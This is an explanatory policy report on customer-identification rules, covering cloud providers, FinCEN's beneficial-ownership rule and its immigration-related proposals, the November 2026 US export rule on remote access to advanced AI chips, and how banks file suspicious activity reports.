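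Commenters also argued that covering foreign subsidiaries would exceed Trump's order, and Commerce agreed that a foreign subsidiary is not itself a US provider. This stays within the order's limits, but it could leave a large gap if an American company sells computing power from data centers that its subsidiary owns abroad.

Privacy objections go back to the first days of the policy. The law firm Wiley warned in *A Final Trump EO Would Regulate Cloud, Software and Remote Computing Services* that the order could expand the government's ability to monitor and track people who use internet services. A log of every IP address and access time can show where and when a customer works. For a dissident who runs a website from an American server, that log could be dangerous even if the provider never meant to share it.

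The proposal includes some privacy protection. Providers would keep routine identity records themselves rather than send them all to the government, and they would have to limit employees' access and use encryption or similar safeguards. The government would still receive personal details in AI training reports, and when granting exemptions it could favor companies that had voluntarily given investigators information. That preference weakens the protection, because a provider that wants an exemption has a reason to cooperate before anyone obtains a court order.

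Another concern was European privacy law. Commerce replied that the data was either unprotected or fell within an exemption, but it did not address each item separately. IP addresses needed closer analysis because European law often treats them as personal data. The proposal also did not require providers to delete the data they had collected to confirm that a customer was American, though Commerce asked whether it should.

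The conflict between security and convenience is clearest for free trials, which the rules would cover, as Trump's order had specified. Covering them makes sense because an attacker who can get a free server with a throwaway email address doesn't need a paid one. But a full identity check for an hour's free use would drive many people away, and a trial may have no payment source to record. Providers could adapt their methods to the risk but would still have to collect the same minimum data from every foreign customer. Commerce could exempt a type of account, though the exemption would depend on security practices that a small provider may not have.

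Some commenters doubted that the proposed rules would stop capable attackers, who know how to get around identity checks. The proposal has no effective safeguard against attackers who hire someone with genuine identity documents to hold an account. The best defense of it is the more modest claim that payment and connection records would still give investigators leads. Other commenters warned that the special measures would drive foreign customers to foreign providers. Commerce's duty to consider American competitiveness when it chooses a measure partly addresses this concern, but customers might leave earlier because they feared one.

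### What survived the AI order

The proposal imposed no obligations when it appeared. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS* (2024) gives April 29, 2024 as the deadline for comments. Commerce does not appear to have finalized or formally withdrawn the proposal since then, so as of late 2026 it is probably dormant.

On January 20, 2025, Trump revoked Biden's AI order, including its instructions on foreign resellers and on requiring reports of foreign AI training. The revocation did not cover Trump's own 2021 order, which gives Commerce some basis for acting on foreign resellers because it mentions verifying people who sublease cloud services. The White House's *Taking Additional Steps With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, a January 2025 message to Congress, still lists the 2021 order among the amendments to the cyber emergency.

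Commerce could therefore probably still finalize the identity checks, the special measures and the exemptions, as long as presidents keep renewing the emergency each year. The draft regulation cites IEEPA, the National Emergencies Act and two of Trump's orders as its legal authorities, but not Biden's order. The AI reports would be harder to keep because Trump's 2021 order covers identity, payment and access records but does not mention training runs, so a president would probably have to issue a new instruction.

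The government has since used a different law to restrict remote access to advanced chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) traces the November 2026 rule to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which doesn't depend on the cyber emergency. Under that rule, exporters are expected to keep records of foreign data centers' customer checks, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Those checks are meant to find customers with owners or parent companies in China and certain other countries, so a customer's own name and address would often not be enough.

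## Finding the people and parent companies behind a customer

A shell company has few or no employees and no real business. Many have lawful uses, such as holding a building for a group of investors. But a shell company can also open a bank account or sign a cloud contract in its own name while the person who controls it stays hidden. Shell companies are easy to set up in the United States, where forming a company takes only a short filing with a state, which usually doesn't ask who will own it.

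Until May 2018, US banks had no general duty to identify the people behind a corporate customer. That month they had to start complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Rule, which FinCEN had issued in 2016. Compliance Alliance's *Grand Opening, Grand Closing* quotes FinCEN's reasoning that criminals and kleptocrats had been able to use the financial system anonymously. The rule also covers securities brokers, mutual funds and some commodities firms. FinCEN estimated that it would apply to about 8 million new accounts a year, according to Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026).

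### Two tests for a beneficial owner

eCFR's *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers*, the text of the rule, requires a bank to identify every individual who directly or indirectly owns 25 percent or more of a company's equity (the ownership test) and one individual with significant responsibility for running it, such as the chief executive (the control test). At most four people can own 25 percent each, so a company has between one and five beneficial owners. The two founders of Northfield Software own half each, so the bank needs both names, and one founder can also be the control person. If five people owned 20 percent each, the bank would need only the control person's name.

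Many owners hold their shares through other companies. To find an indirect stake, the bank multiplies the percentages along the chain. If an investor owns 60 percent of a holding company that owns 40 percent of the customer, his indirect stake is 0.60 × 0.40, or 24 percent, which is too little to meet the ownership test. If the holding company owned 50 percent of the customer instead, his stake would be 0.60 × 0.50, or 30 percent, and the bank would have to identify him. The bank adds together stakes that one person holds through different chains. In an example from FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026), a woman owns 20 percent of the customer through one company and 16⅔ percent through another. Her total of 36⅔ percent makes her a beneficial owner, although neither stake would do so alone.

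Multiplying the stakes along an ownership chain measures a person's economic share, which can be much smaller than their control. The investor whose calculated stake is 24 percent controls the holding company, so he decides how it votes its 40 percent of the customer. Longer chains widen the difference. If a person owns 51 percent of one company, that company owns 51 percent of a second, and the second owns 51 percent of the customer, the person can outvote everyone else at each level. Their calculated stake is only 0.51³, or about 13 percent.

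The control test may not catch this person either, because the bank needs only one name and a hired chief executive qualifies. A bank may choose to ask about smaller stakes or more managers when a customer looks risky. FinCEN explains that a bank may also decide that monitoring the account more closely would be more useful.

The exclusions matter even more for a compute rule. When a trust owns a quarter or more of a company, the bank identifies the trustee, not the people who benefit from the trust. If the owner is a company whose shares are registered under US securities law, the bank doesn't have to identify anyone behind that stake. This exemption is reasonable for preventing money laundering, since such companies publish a lot about themselves. But if a Chinese technology company with shares listed in New York rented chips through an American subsidiary, a bank-style check would require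 at most the name of one executive at the subsidiary, so the subsidiary could fill in the form completely and truthfully without mentioning China.

Under the CDD Rule, banks have to identify the people behind a customer, but an export rule also has to cover the customer's parent companies. The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips therefore requires checking where a customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters.

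### Taking the customer's word

The person opening the account names the beneficial owners and certifies that the information is correct to the best of their knowledge. The bank then verifies the identity of each person named. Its methods must include the same elements as its checks on individual customers, but it can accept a photocopy of a license or passport.

The bank doesn't have to investigate the ownership structure or establish that these people own the company. It may rely on the customer's answer unless it knows facts that would reasonably cast doubt on it. As the National Law Review points out, verifying someone's identity is different from independently establishing that they own or control the company.

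A launderer can therefore pay a student to pose as the only owner of his company. Like any hired account holder, she would pass the identity check. FinCEN's guidance forbids companies from naming such "straw men", but leaves it to the company to name the right person, which a company set up to hide its owner is unlikely to do. The check still gives investigators a real person to question and a record of the false answer. It also stops people who are unwilling to lie or to trust a paid stand-in with their money.

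The political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested an earlier step, the purchase of the shell company. For their 2014 book *Global Shell Games*, they posed as consultants and sent more than 7,000 emails to about 3,700 firms in 182 countries that set up companies for clients. International standards call for identifying the owners of shell companies. The researchers randomly varied the emails. Some suggested a risk of corruption or terrorism, some mentioned the international rules, and some offered extra money for confidentiality.

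In 48 percent of replies, the firms did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 percent they did not ask for any identity documents. Firms in tax havens followed the standards more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Mentioning the rules did not improve compliance, and offering a premium made it worse.

The researchers didn't buy the companies, so some firms might have asked for documents later. Many firms never replied, and some of them may have been refusing. American incorporation agents also had no general legal duty to identify owners, which helps explain their poor results. The 48 percent therefore doesn't estimate how often banks fail, particularly since the study predates the CDD Rule. But it means a bank or compute provider shouldn't treat incorporation papers as evidence that somebody has checked the owner.

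### A registry that no longer covers most companies

Banks could check the customer's answer against a government registry. Congress ordered one in the Corporate Transparency Act, part of the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020. FinCEN's first proposed regulations would have required corporations, limited liability companies and similar entities to report everyone who owned at least 25 percent or exercised "substantial control", according to the ABA Banking Journal (2021). This was broader than the CDD Rule, which requires only one person to be identified under its control test. The investor who held a majority at every level but only 13 percent overall might have had to appear in the registry.

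In March 2025, FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners. Foreign companies registered to do business there still had to report, but no longer had to include their American owners. WilmerHale dates the final rule to August 2026. PolicyRisk's *Treasury Eyes Ban on Transactions with Shady Mexican Casinos*, which quotes FinCEN's summary, describes the final rule as adopting the 2025 rule with limited changes.

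The exemption depends on where a company was formed as well as who owns it, so a foreign buyer can stay out of the registry by forming a company in Delaware instead of registering a foreign one. Most of a US bank's business customers are American companies, and for these the bank again relies mainly on what the customer tells it.

### Fewer repeat checks

The CDD Rule originally required banks to identify and verify a company's beneficial owners every time it opened an account, with narrow exceptions. A company that opened a checking account and a card-processing account on the same day could go through the check twice. On February 13, 2026, FinCEN issued an order letting banks drop the automatic repeats. As National Law Review's *FinCEN Relaxes the Requirements to Identify the Beneficial Owners* (2026) sets out, a bank that uses this relief must check the owners in three situations:

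- when the company first opens an account with the bank
- when the bank learns facts that reasonably call the earlier information into question
- when the bank's own risk-based procedures require a new check

WilmerHale welcomes the change because collecting the same information again has little value and annoys customers, but Compliance Alliance describes the repeat check as a foundational guardrail against anonymous access. If Northfield's founders sold the company in its second year and it opened another account in its third, the old rule would have made the bank ask who owned it. Under the relief, the bank might not ask until its next scheduled review, unless a new signatory, for example, alerted it to the sale. But a new owner who wanted to hide could have lied under the old rule too, so the repeat check was mostly good at catching honest customers who had forgotten to report a change.

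On November 17, 2026, FinCEN proposed to make the relief permanent (91 Fed. Reg. 74514). It asked whether "reliability" was the right word for the second trigger, since an answer that was reliable when the customer gave it can become outdated if ownership changes. The proposal would also let banks get the owners' details from third parties, such as data vendors, provided the customer certifies those details. A bank could find discrepancies by comparing a vendor's records with what the customer says, but it would learn nothing new about who owns the company if it only used the vendor to fill in the form faster.

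Comments are due by January 19, 2027, and the changes would take effect 90 days after FinCEN publishes a final rule. Until then, the 2016 rule and the February relief remain in force.

### Immigration status

The most disputed parts of the proposal concern immigrants. They carry out Executive Order 14406 of May 19, 2026, which called for a review of the CIP rule and directed the Treasury to propose stronger due diligence.

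One proposed change would stop banks from accepting an Individual Taxpayer Identification Number (ITIN) as the identifying number of a company's beneficial owner. The IRS issues ITINs to people who need a taxpayer number but cannot get a Social Security number. A foreign owner would instead need a Social Security number, a passport, an alien identification card or a similar government document with a photograph. The CIP rule would still accept ITINs, as Crowell & Moring's *FinCEN Proposes Changes to the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Rule* (2026) notes. A baker without a Social Security number could therefore open a personal account with her ITIN but would need her passport details to be listed as her bakery's owner.

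The other change would expressly allow banks to ask about a beneficial owner's immigration status and permission to work when "other risk indicators or supervisory concerns" warranted it. Banks would have no general duty to ask.

The administration's case rests on security. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) blames gaps in customer identification for letting in terrorists, drug traffickers and money launderers. In June, FinCEN and three other regulators had warned banks about payroll fraud and false papers used to pass employment checks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the proposal would reduce unnecessary burdens and give institutions more flexibility against crime, as Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026) reports. The chairman of the FDIC (2026) also welcomed it. A reasonable argument for the ITIN change in particular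 is that a passport has a photograph and an ITIN doesn't. FinCEN expects that ITIN holders who are in the country lawfully and allowed to work will have another document.

The strongest criticism of the proposal is that it lets banks decide when to ask without defining the risk indicators or supervisory concerns that would justify asking. Crowell & Moring warns that a bank that questions only some customers, or turns them away because of their answers, could face discrimination claims. California, for example, prohibits discrimination over immigration status but exempts checks that the law requires. Because the proposal would only permit the questions, a bank might not be able to use that exemption. The proposal also accepts foreign passports but lists foreign identification from an owner who lives in the United States as a possible sign of higher risk, so such an owner could face extra questions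 for presenting an accepted document.

Asking about immigration status seems a weak way to find the person behind a shell company. Biometric Update's *Treasury proposes immigration status checks in financial identity verification* notes that having an ITIN does not by itself establish immigration status or permission to work. Even if the bank knew someone's status, it still wouldn't know whether she owns the company or is standing in for somebody else. Asking may help when the bank has a specific suspicion of payroll fraud or false papers, but then it already has a reason to investigate.

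### When identity data gets a new purpose

Opponents of identification systems often worry that governments will later use them for something else. Executive Order 14406 is a useful test of this concern because the CDD Rule was clearly created to stop criminals from hiding behind companies. The administration can argue that it is still pursuing that original purpose, since people who work under false papers may also commit financial crimes.

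But the order's stated aims are broader. Morgan Lewis' *New Executive Order Pressures Lenders to Account for Citizenship Status* (2026) reports that the order says the government will not permit risks from extending credit or financial services to "the inadmissible and removable alien population". That covers people because of their immigration status, even if no one suspects them of laundering money. The Associated Press' *Treasury Warns Banks of 'Red Flags' Tied to Undocumented Customers* (2026) describes the June advisory as part of the administration's effort to clamp down on immigration.

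The change was also fast. The advisory came 17 days after the order, and the proposed rule came within six months. In between, regulators issued guidance on lending to people without permission to work, and the Treasury expanded banks' data-sharing rules, a move that ABC News' *Treasury expands bank data-sharing rules tied to Trump immigration crackdown* (2026) connects to immigration enforcement. The administration did all this through executive action, without a new law from Congress.

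The worry is therefore justified, though so far there is stronger evidence of new questions than of new uses for the answers. *Compliance expectations muddied with immigration advisory* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that regulators still do not require banks to verify citizenship. The proposal would not require it either, and it would not order banks to send the answers to immigration authorities. But the June advisory asked banks to mark related suspicious activity reports with a new term, which makes those reports easier for officials to find. A bank may also treat an optional question as expected if its regulator keeps raising the subject. WilmerHale warns that Congress, states or a later administration may examine why banks collected immigration data and whether they shared it to help enforcement.

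Identification systems don't always grow. The same administration reduced what American companies had to report to the ownership registry. But the purposes of these systems can change with the government. A compute provider's files could contain the names of foreign researchers, their employers and the places they log in from, all of which might interest immigration or intelligence agencies. If lawmakers want to limit such uses, they should write the permitted purposes and a deletion date into the statute, because a promise in a regulation or its preamble would be much easier to reverse.

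### What a compute provider could reuse

A compute provider could use the banks' certification form, 25 percent calculation and methods for verifying the people named. These are familiar to companies and fairly cheap. For export control, the provider would also have to ask about each parent company up to the top of the chain, including where it is headquartered and who can appoint its directors. It should also track control separately from economic ownership, so that three successive 51 percent stakes count as control and not as a 13 percent stake.

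Reusing a bank's check would be harder, because a cloud company has none of the contracts that let banks rely on each other's work. A new law could let cloud companies use banks' checks, perhaps with the customer's consent, but they would mostly receive the verified identities of people named as owners, without confirmation that those people own the business.

Public registries could help with some customers. Britain, for example, publishes the names of people with significant control over its companies, so a provider could compare them with the names on the customer's form. A match would be weak evidence if the company supplied both sets of names, but a mismatch would be a good reason to ask questions. The US registry would be much less useful because it is closed to the public, and companies formed in the United States have not had to report to it since March 2025.

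The largest compute customers are few enough that providers can trace their ownership more thoroughly than banks usually do. Before signing a contract worth tens of millions of dollars, a provider can ask for share registers, audited accounts and a chart of every company above the customer. It can also require notice before ownership changes and suspend access if the customer fails to give it. These demands would make little sense for somebody renting one server for an afternoon.

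Even a full ownership chart would not reveal that a genuine company is secretly renting chips for a barred buyer. To detect that, the provider would need evidence from the account, such as who pays the bills and where users log in from.

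## The November 2026 US rule on remote access to advanced chips

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not legally buy the most advanced American chips could usually rent them in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to end this with an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It took effect on November 19, the day BIS published it, although the public can comment until January 19, 2027. The rule makes chip sellers find out who rents computing power from the foreign data centers they supply.

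### Buying and renting

BIS had already closed one way around its sales restrictions by requiring a license, from November 17, 2023, to supply advanced chips to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau headquartered* (2026). But a Malaysian-owned data center in Malaysia was not a Chinese subsidiary, and its Chinese customers used the chips remotely without taking possession of them. BIS had advised in January 2009 and again in 2014 that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

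Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then began to rank regularly among the top ten importers of advanced AI chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes this to data centers built to serve customers in China. That is plausible, but import figures don't show who used the chips, and the same article suggests that some may have been diverted to China.

The Biden administration had tried a much broader remedy. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published on January 15, 2025 and usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, on terms that varied by country. It also added a control on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but left it in the regulations for another eighteen months. The November 2026 rule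 formally repeals most of it, including the control on model weights. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), one part that survives is the worldwide reach of US controls over advanced chips made abroad with American technology.

BIS has thus largely replaced limits on countries with limits on customers, which only work if somebody checks who the customers are.

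### Twelve million TPP

The new section 744.24 of the export regulations applies to advanced chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology. A company needs a license to ship them to a foreign data center if it knows that the data center gives or will give "restricted companies" access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. The term here means companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo. The list includes China, Iran and North Korea, but also Haiti and Lebanon, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS decides license applications case by case.

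Total processing performance (TPP) is BIS's rating for a chip. It is the chip's top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and 990 × 16 is roughly its official rating of 15,832. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives 757.96, so a data center passes the threshold when it gives restricted companies access to 758 H100s. National Law Review made the same calculation for other hardware:

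| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to pass the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X chip | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack of 72 chips | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack of 72 chips | 3,888,000 | 4 |

Four racks is a small installation, and as chips get faster, the threshold will cover even smaller ones unless BIS raises it. The threshold is already less than half of the 26.9 million TPP that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive each year without a license.

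The threshold is also far below the level at which the 2024 cloud proposal would probably have required a report. At full speed, 758 H100s perform about 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, so they would need more than four years to reach the 10²⁶ operations in President Biden's AI order. BIS is therefore restricting much more than the largest training runs. It wants to limit both the training and the running of advanced models because it fears that China's military and intelligence services could use them to develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

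Aggregate TPP is a sum of chip ratings, so it does not reflect how long the chips are rented. A Chinese company that rented 800 H100s for a weekend would apparently exceed the threshold, while one that rented 700 for three years would stay below it despite getting hundreds of times as much computation.

### Splitting the order

Like launderers who use structuring, chip customers could split a large order to stay below the threshold. The rule partly addresses this by adding up access across "linked data centers", which are sites connected so that they share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system. The link can be digital, so if a Chinese company rented 400 H100s in Johor and 400 in Jakarta from an operator that ran both sites as one pool, the rule would count all 800.

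Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that the rule leaves unclear whether an operator must combine access by separate restricted customers. Three unrelated Chinese companies with 300 H100s each would together have access to 14.2 million TPP, but each alone would have less than half of the threshold. The wording quoted from the rule uses the plural "companies", which suggests that their access should be combined, and a cautious operator would combine it.

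Splitting an order among unrelated operators looks easier. A company that rented 700 H100s from each of three operators would have 2,100, but no data center or linked group would exceed the threshold. The operators might not know about each other. Training one large model across three unconnected clouds would be difficult, but work such as answering users' questions would be easy to divide among them.

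### Whose access counts

Law firms describe the customer test differently. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) includes companies "owned or controlled by" people or entities in a restricted country. Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Restricting Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) refers to companies "ultimately owned by a company headquartered in" a restricted country. BIS's preamble refers to an entity headquartered in such a country or "whose ultimate parent company is headquartered" there.

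Suppose a woman in Shanghai personally owns a company with its headquarters and staff in Singapore. The company probably isn't restricted under BIS's wording, since it has no parent company, but it is restricted under Jones Day's.

The broader version probably comes from Note 3 to the new section, which says BIS expects a data center to check whether its customers are under "direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons located or headquartered in a restricted country. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reads the note as widening "ultimate parent" to cover control as well as ownership. A more literal reading is that the data center must look for all such owners, but a license is necessary only when the headquarters test is met. The literal reading fits the text better. However, BIS says it wants to stop companies from escaping the rule "through corporate restructurings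 or spinoffs", so a careful data center would probably ask for advice before accepting the Singapore company.

The wording the law firms quote from Note 3 sets no minimum ownership percentage, unlike the banks' 25 percent test. A data center operator would have to decide for itself whether a Chinese fund's 5 percent stake in a customer matters.

The control also covers computing power that reaches a restricted company through somebody else. Suppose Northfield Software, the small American company from the bank examples, rented 800 H100s in Malaysia to train a model for a client in Beijing. Northfield is not restricted, but according to the preamble, its supplier would need a license if the supplier knew about the client. The same applies if a customer helps train a model for a restricted company, or merely provides the company with one. Read literally, this could include a French developer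 that rents thousands of chips abroad and sells a few subscriptions to a company in Shanghai. BIS may not have meant to go that far, and it isn't clear how much of the developer's capacity would count. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer advises that data centers may have to rewrite their contracts to get information about their customers' customers.

### Chips already in place

A data center operator can break the rule without importing anything. BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a "transfer (in-country)", a category that normally covers passing goods from one party to another within a foreign country. An operator that bought its chips lawfully and later signed a large Chinese customer would need a license, even if the chips never moved or changed owners. WilmerHale notes that the requirement applies to operators that had no part in importing the chips, and that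 BIS made no exception for foreign data centers run by American companies.

Sellers that ship without a license must tell the buyer about this restriction. The buyer then can't easily claim ignorance, but neither BIS nor the seller can learn from the notice whether the buyer has changed its customers.

Data centers that were already providing a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue. They must have the license by then, not just have applied for it, so whether they can continue depends partly on how fast BIS processes applications. The provision does not define "significant", although BIS seems to have the 12 million TPP threshold in mind. Data centers that continue without a license "face future export restrictions", which could cut them off from new chips.

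### Exceptions and extra licenses

A data center may provide computing power to restricted companies for a "commercial recommender system" without a license if it reports the arrangement to BIS. Online shops and social media companies use such systems to choose which products or posts to show, and BIS considers this use less dangerous than others. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for this purpose, and systems that incorporate generative models don't qualify, according to Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026).

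This exception is hard to police because the same chips can run a recommendation system during the day and train a language model at night. A data center would have to rely on its customers' word or negotiate the right to inspect their work.

Section 744.24 does not cover computing power rented inside the United States, because installing a chip there is not an export. A Chinese company could rent 5,000 H100s in Virginia without triggering the new control. The dormant 2024 cloud proposal would have required the American provider to identify that customer.

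BIS added a license requirement for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, based only on the destination, because it considers the risk too high that the chips will be diverted. The requirement applies even if the data center has no Chinese customers. Recipients with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, but the seller must then send BIS monthly reports. Holland & Knight says the United Arab Emirates also has a new license requirement, with an exception for certain approved companies, but BIS's own summary names only the five countries.

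The Commerce Secretary can add more countries. BIS also threatens measures such as import restrictions against governments that tolerate evasion, which gives those governments a reason to watch their own data centers.

### Knowledge instead of a program

A bank must have a written program for identifying its customers, and examiners can criticize that program even if no criminal has ever used the bank. Section 744.24 instead applies to individual transactions. A company breaks the law when it ships or transfers chips without a required license, and whether it needed one depends on what it knew.

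A seller with no compliance system might therefore break no law if every data center it supplied turned out to have only permitted customers. This spares careful small sellers a lot of paperwork. But BIS may not discover a weak system until the chips have been in use for months, whereas a bank examiner can find a weakness before it leads to a violation.

A standard based on knowledge can also reward companies for not asking questions. The export regulations reduce this problem by defining knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, and Note 3 reduces it further. To show that it lacked knowledge, a seller should obtain enough information about the data center's know-your-customer checks and be able to give it to BIS. If the data center cannot or will not supply that information, BIS treats this as a red flag. The seller then "presumptively" has knowledge, and must resolve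 the doubt or get a license before it ships.

Suppose the operator of a data center in Poland orders 2,000 chips from a server maker but refuses to discuss its customers because its contracts promise them confidentiality. A bank in a similar position can consider everything it has learned and decide whether it has a reasonable belief about who its customer is. The server maker has less freedom, because the refusal alone establishes presumed knowledge. It could ask an independent auditor to review the operator's customer list, or it could apply for a license.

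In practice, the presumption forces data centers to have something like a bank's anti-money-laundering program, which the seller inspects instead of BIS. BIS therefore doesn't need inspectors in every country, and a data center that wants more chips next year has a strong reason to cooperate with its supplier. But the seller wants the sale to go through, so it has little reason to search for mistakes once it has an answer that looks complete. A false answer is also much more useful to an evader than a refusal.

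The seller's knowledge also counts only at the time of the transaction. A bank has to keep comparing a customer's activity with what it knows about them, but the server maker doesn't have to keep checking after it delivers the chips. If the data center signs a Chinese customer a month later, the data center's operator needs the license, not the server maker.

### The January 2026 condition

BIS had already used know-your-customer checks in a rule on selling certain chips to China, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on January 15. One condition for a license is that the company receiving the chips will use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to prevent remote access by unauthorized parties. The applicant must also list remote users that are located, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran,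 North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela. BIS and other agencies review this information before deciding on the license.

This condition is closer to a bank's duty, because it covers the recipient's procedures as well as the sale. The list of names is also useful, because officials can compare it with their own intelligence before any chips leave the country. After delivery, however, a company in China runs the checks, and American officials would find it hard to inspect them there. An independent laboratory must test what the chips in every shipment can do before they leave the United States, but it does not check who will use them.

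### Did BIS have the power?

BIS based the rule on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. In earlier guidance, BIS held that renting out computing capacity was not subject to its regulations, because the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". WilmerHale considers the new rule a significant exception to that guidance and says it is unclear whether BIS has the authority to impose all of it.

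The critics' best evidence is that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend the 2018 law to remote access through cloud services. The bill had some support from both parties but has not become law. If BIS needed new authority then, it is unclear where it got that authority by November. One reply is that agencies often ask Congress to confirm powers they believe they already have, because a rule is easier to defend in court when the statute behind it is clear. BIS's support for the bill is therefore evidence of doubt within the government but does not prove that BIS lacked the power.

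BIS (2026) said the rule brings remote access into line with existing controls on shipments. The announcement also said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this wording as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue the rule.

BIS's argument is strongest for new shipments. Sending a chip to a foreign data center is an export whatever happens there afterward, and the license requirement depends on how the buyer will use the chip. The argument is weaker for chips already installed, where the only change may be a different customer renting them. WilmerHale adds that BIS doesn't identify which prohibition the 90-day licenses are supposed to lift.

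BIS also claims that some of these rentals were already illegal. The 2023 control requires a license for advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in a restricted country. According to the new preamble, that control covers chips for a data center where a restricted company is the exclusive or primary remote user, with more than half of the total computing power. BIS writes that the control "is not, and has never been limited" to chips delivered to the restricted company.

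The 2023 control, as BIS describes it, has no minimum size. If a Chinese company rented 60 of the 100 chips in a small data center, the supplier would have needed a license under the 2023 control, but the rental would be far below the new threshold. If the company rented 1,000 of the 10,000 H100s in a larger data center, only the new control would apply.

The wording gives BIS some support, since a data center built to serve one Chinese company could reasonably be called a data center "for" that company. But exporters could rely on the 2009 and 2014 advice, and BIS gave no percentage until 2026. Morrison Foerster describes BIS's claims about past data centers as "contestable", and according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), the earlier rules "arguably did not prevent" remote access. BIS's reading is therefore possible, but it would be harsh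 to penalize companies for not having guessed it.

BIS advises companies to voluntarily disclose violations of the 2023 control. A supplier that does so may get more lenient treatment, but it would largely concede BIS's interpretation and might expose its customers. A supplier that does not disclose is betting that a court would reject that interpretation. The Remote Access Security Act, if passed, could give BIS clear authority over future rentals, but it probably would not settle what the 2023 control meant.

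## How banks monitor accounts and report suspicion

A bank must monitor its customers' accounts for as long as they are open and send FinCEN a suspicious activity report (SAR) when it suspects a crime. FinCEN received 4.8 million SARs in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

### From alert to report

Northfield Software, the two-person company from the earlier examples, told its bank to expect a few client payments a month, all by transfer. Suppose somebody then deposits $9,500 in cash into its account on each of four days, and Northfield wires $37,000 to a trading company abroad. A rule in the bank's software flags any account with three or more cash deposits between $8,000 and $10,000 within ten days, so the deposits trigger an alert.

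An analyst looks at the alert first. She can close it quickly if there is an obvious explanation, such as a restaurant's takings over a holiday weekend. A software company has no obvious reason to handle cash, so she passes the case to an investigator. He goes through the account's history, looks up the company that received the wire, and asks the founders where the cash came from. They say a friend lent them the money, and then they stop answering. He might have closed the case if they had sold used computers and could show receipts. Instead, he writes up his findings, and a compliance officer decides whether to file a report.

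The legal test is in eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*. A bank must report transactions that add up to at least $5,000 if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" any of the following:

- the money comes from crime, or the customer is trying to hide that it does
- the customer has designed the transaction to evade the BSA rules
- the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose or is unusual for this customer, and the bank has found no reasonable explanation

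Northfield's deposits probably meet the last two conditions. The bank doesn't need to prove or even identify a crime. But it had to know what business Northfield was in to recognize the deposits as unusual, so monitoring depends on the information the bank collected earlier.

The bank regulators' own rules also cover other crimes, such as fraud against the bank. The reporting threshold for these crimes is $5,000 if the bank can identify a suspect and $25,000 if it can't, with no minimum when a bank insider is involved. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) lists the current thresholds.

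A bank must file a report within 30 calendar days of first detecting facts that may justify one. If it has no suspect, it gets up to 30 more days to identify one. According to the bank examiners' manual, the 30-day period starts when the bank's review gives it reason to suspect something, not when the software generates the alert. A bank with a backlog of alerts can therefore meet the deadline and still report activity that is months old. For urgent matters, such as ongoing money laundering, banks must also telephone law enforcement immediately.

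The bank keeps a copy of the SAR and its supporting documents for five years, and must give investigators the documents on request.

### What the customer may not know

Neither a bank nor its employees may disclose a SAR or any information that would reveal its existence. If Northfield's founders sued the bank and subpoenaed the report, the bank would have to refuse and notify FinCEN. A suspect who learned of a report could destroy evidence, move the money or threaten the person who filed it.

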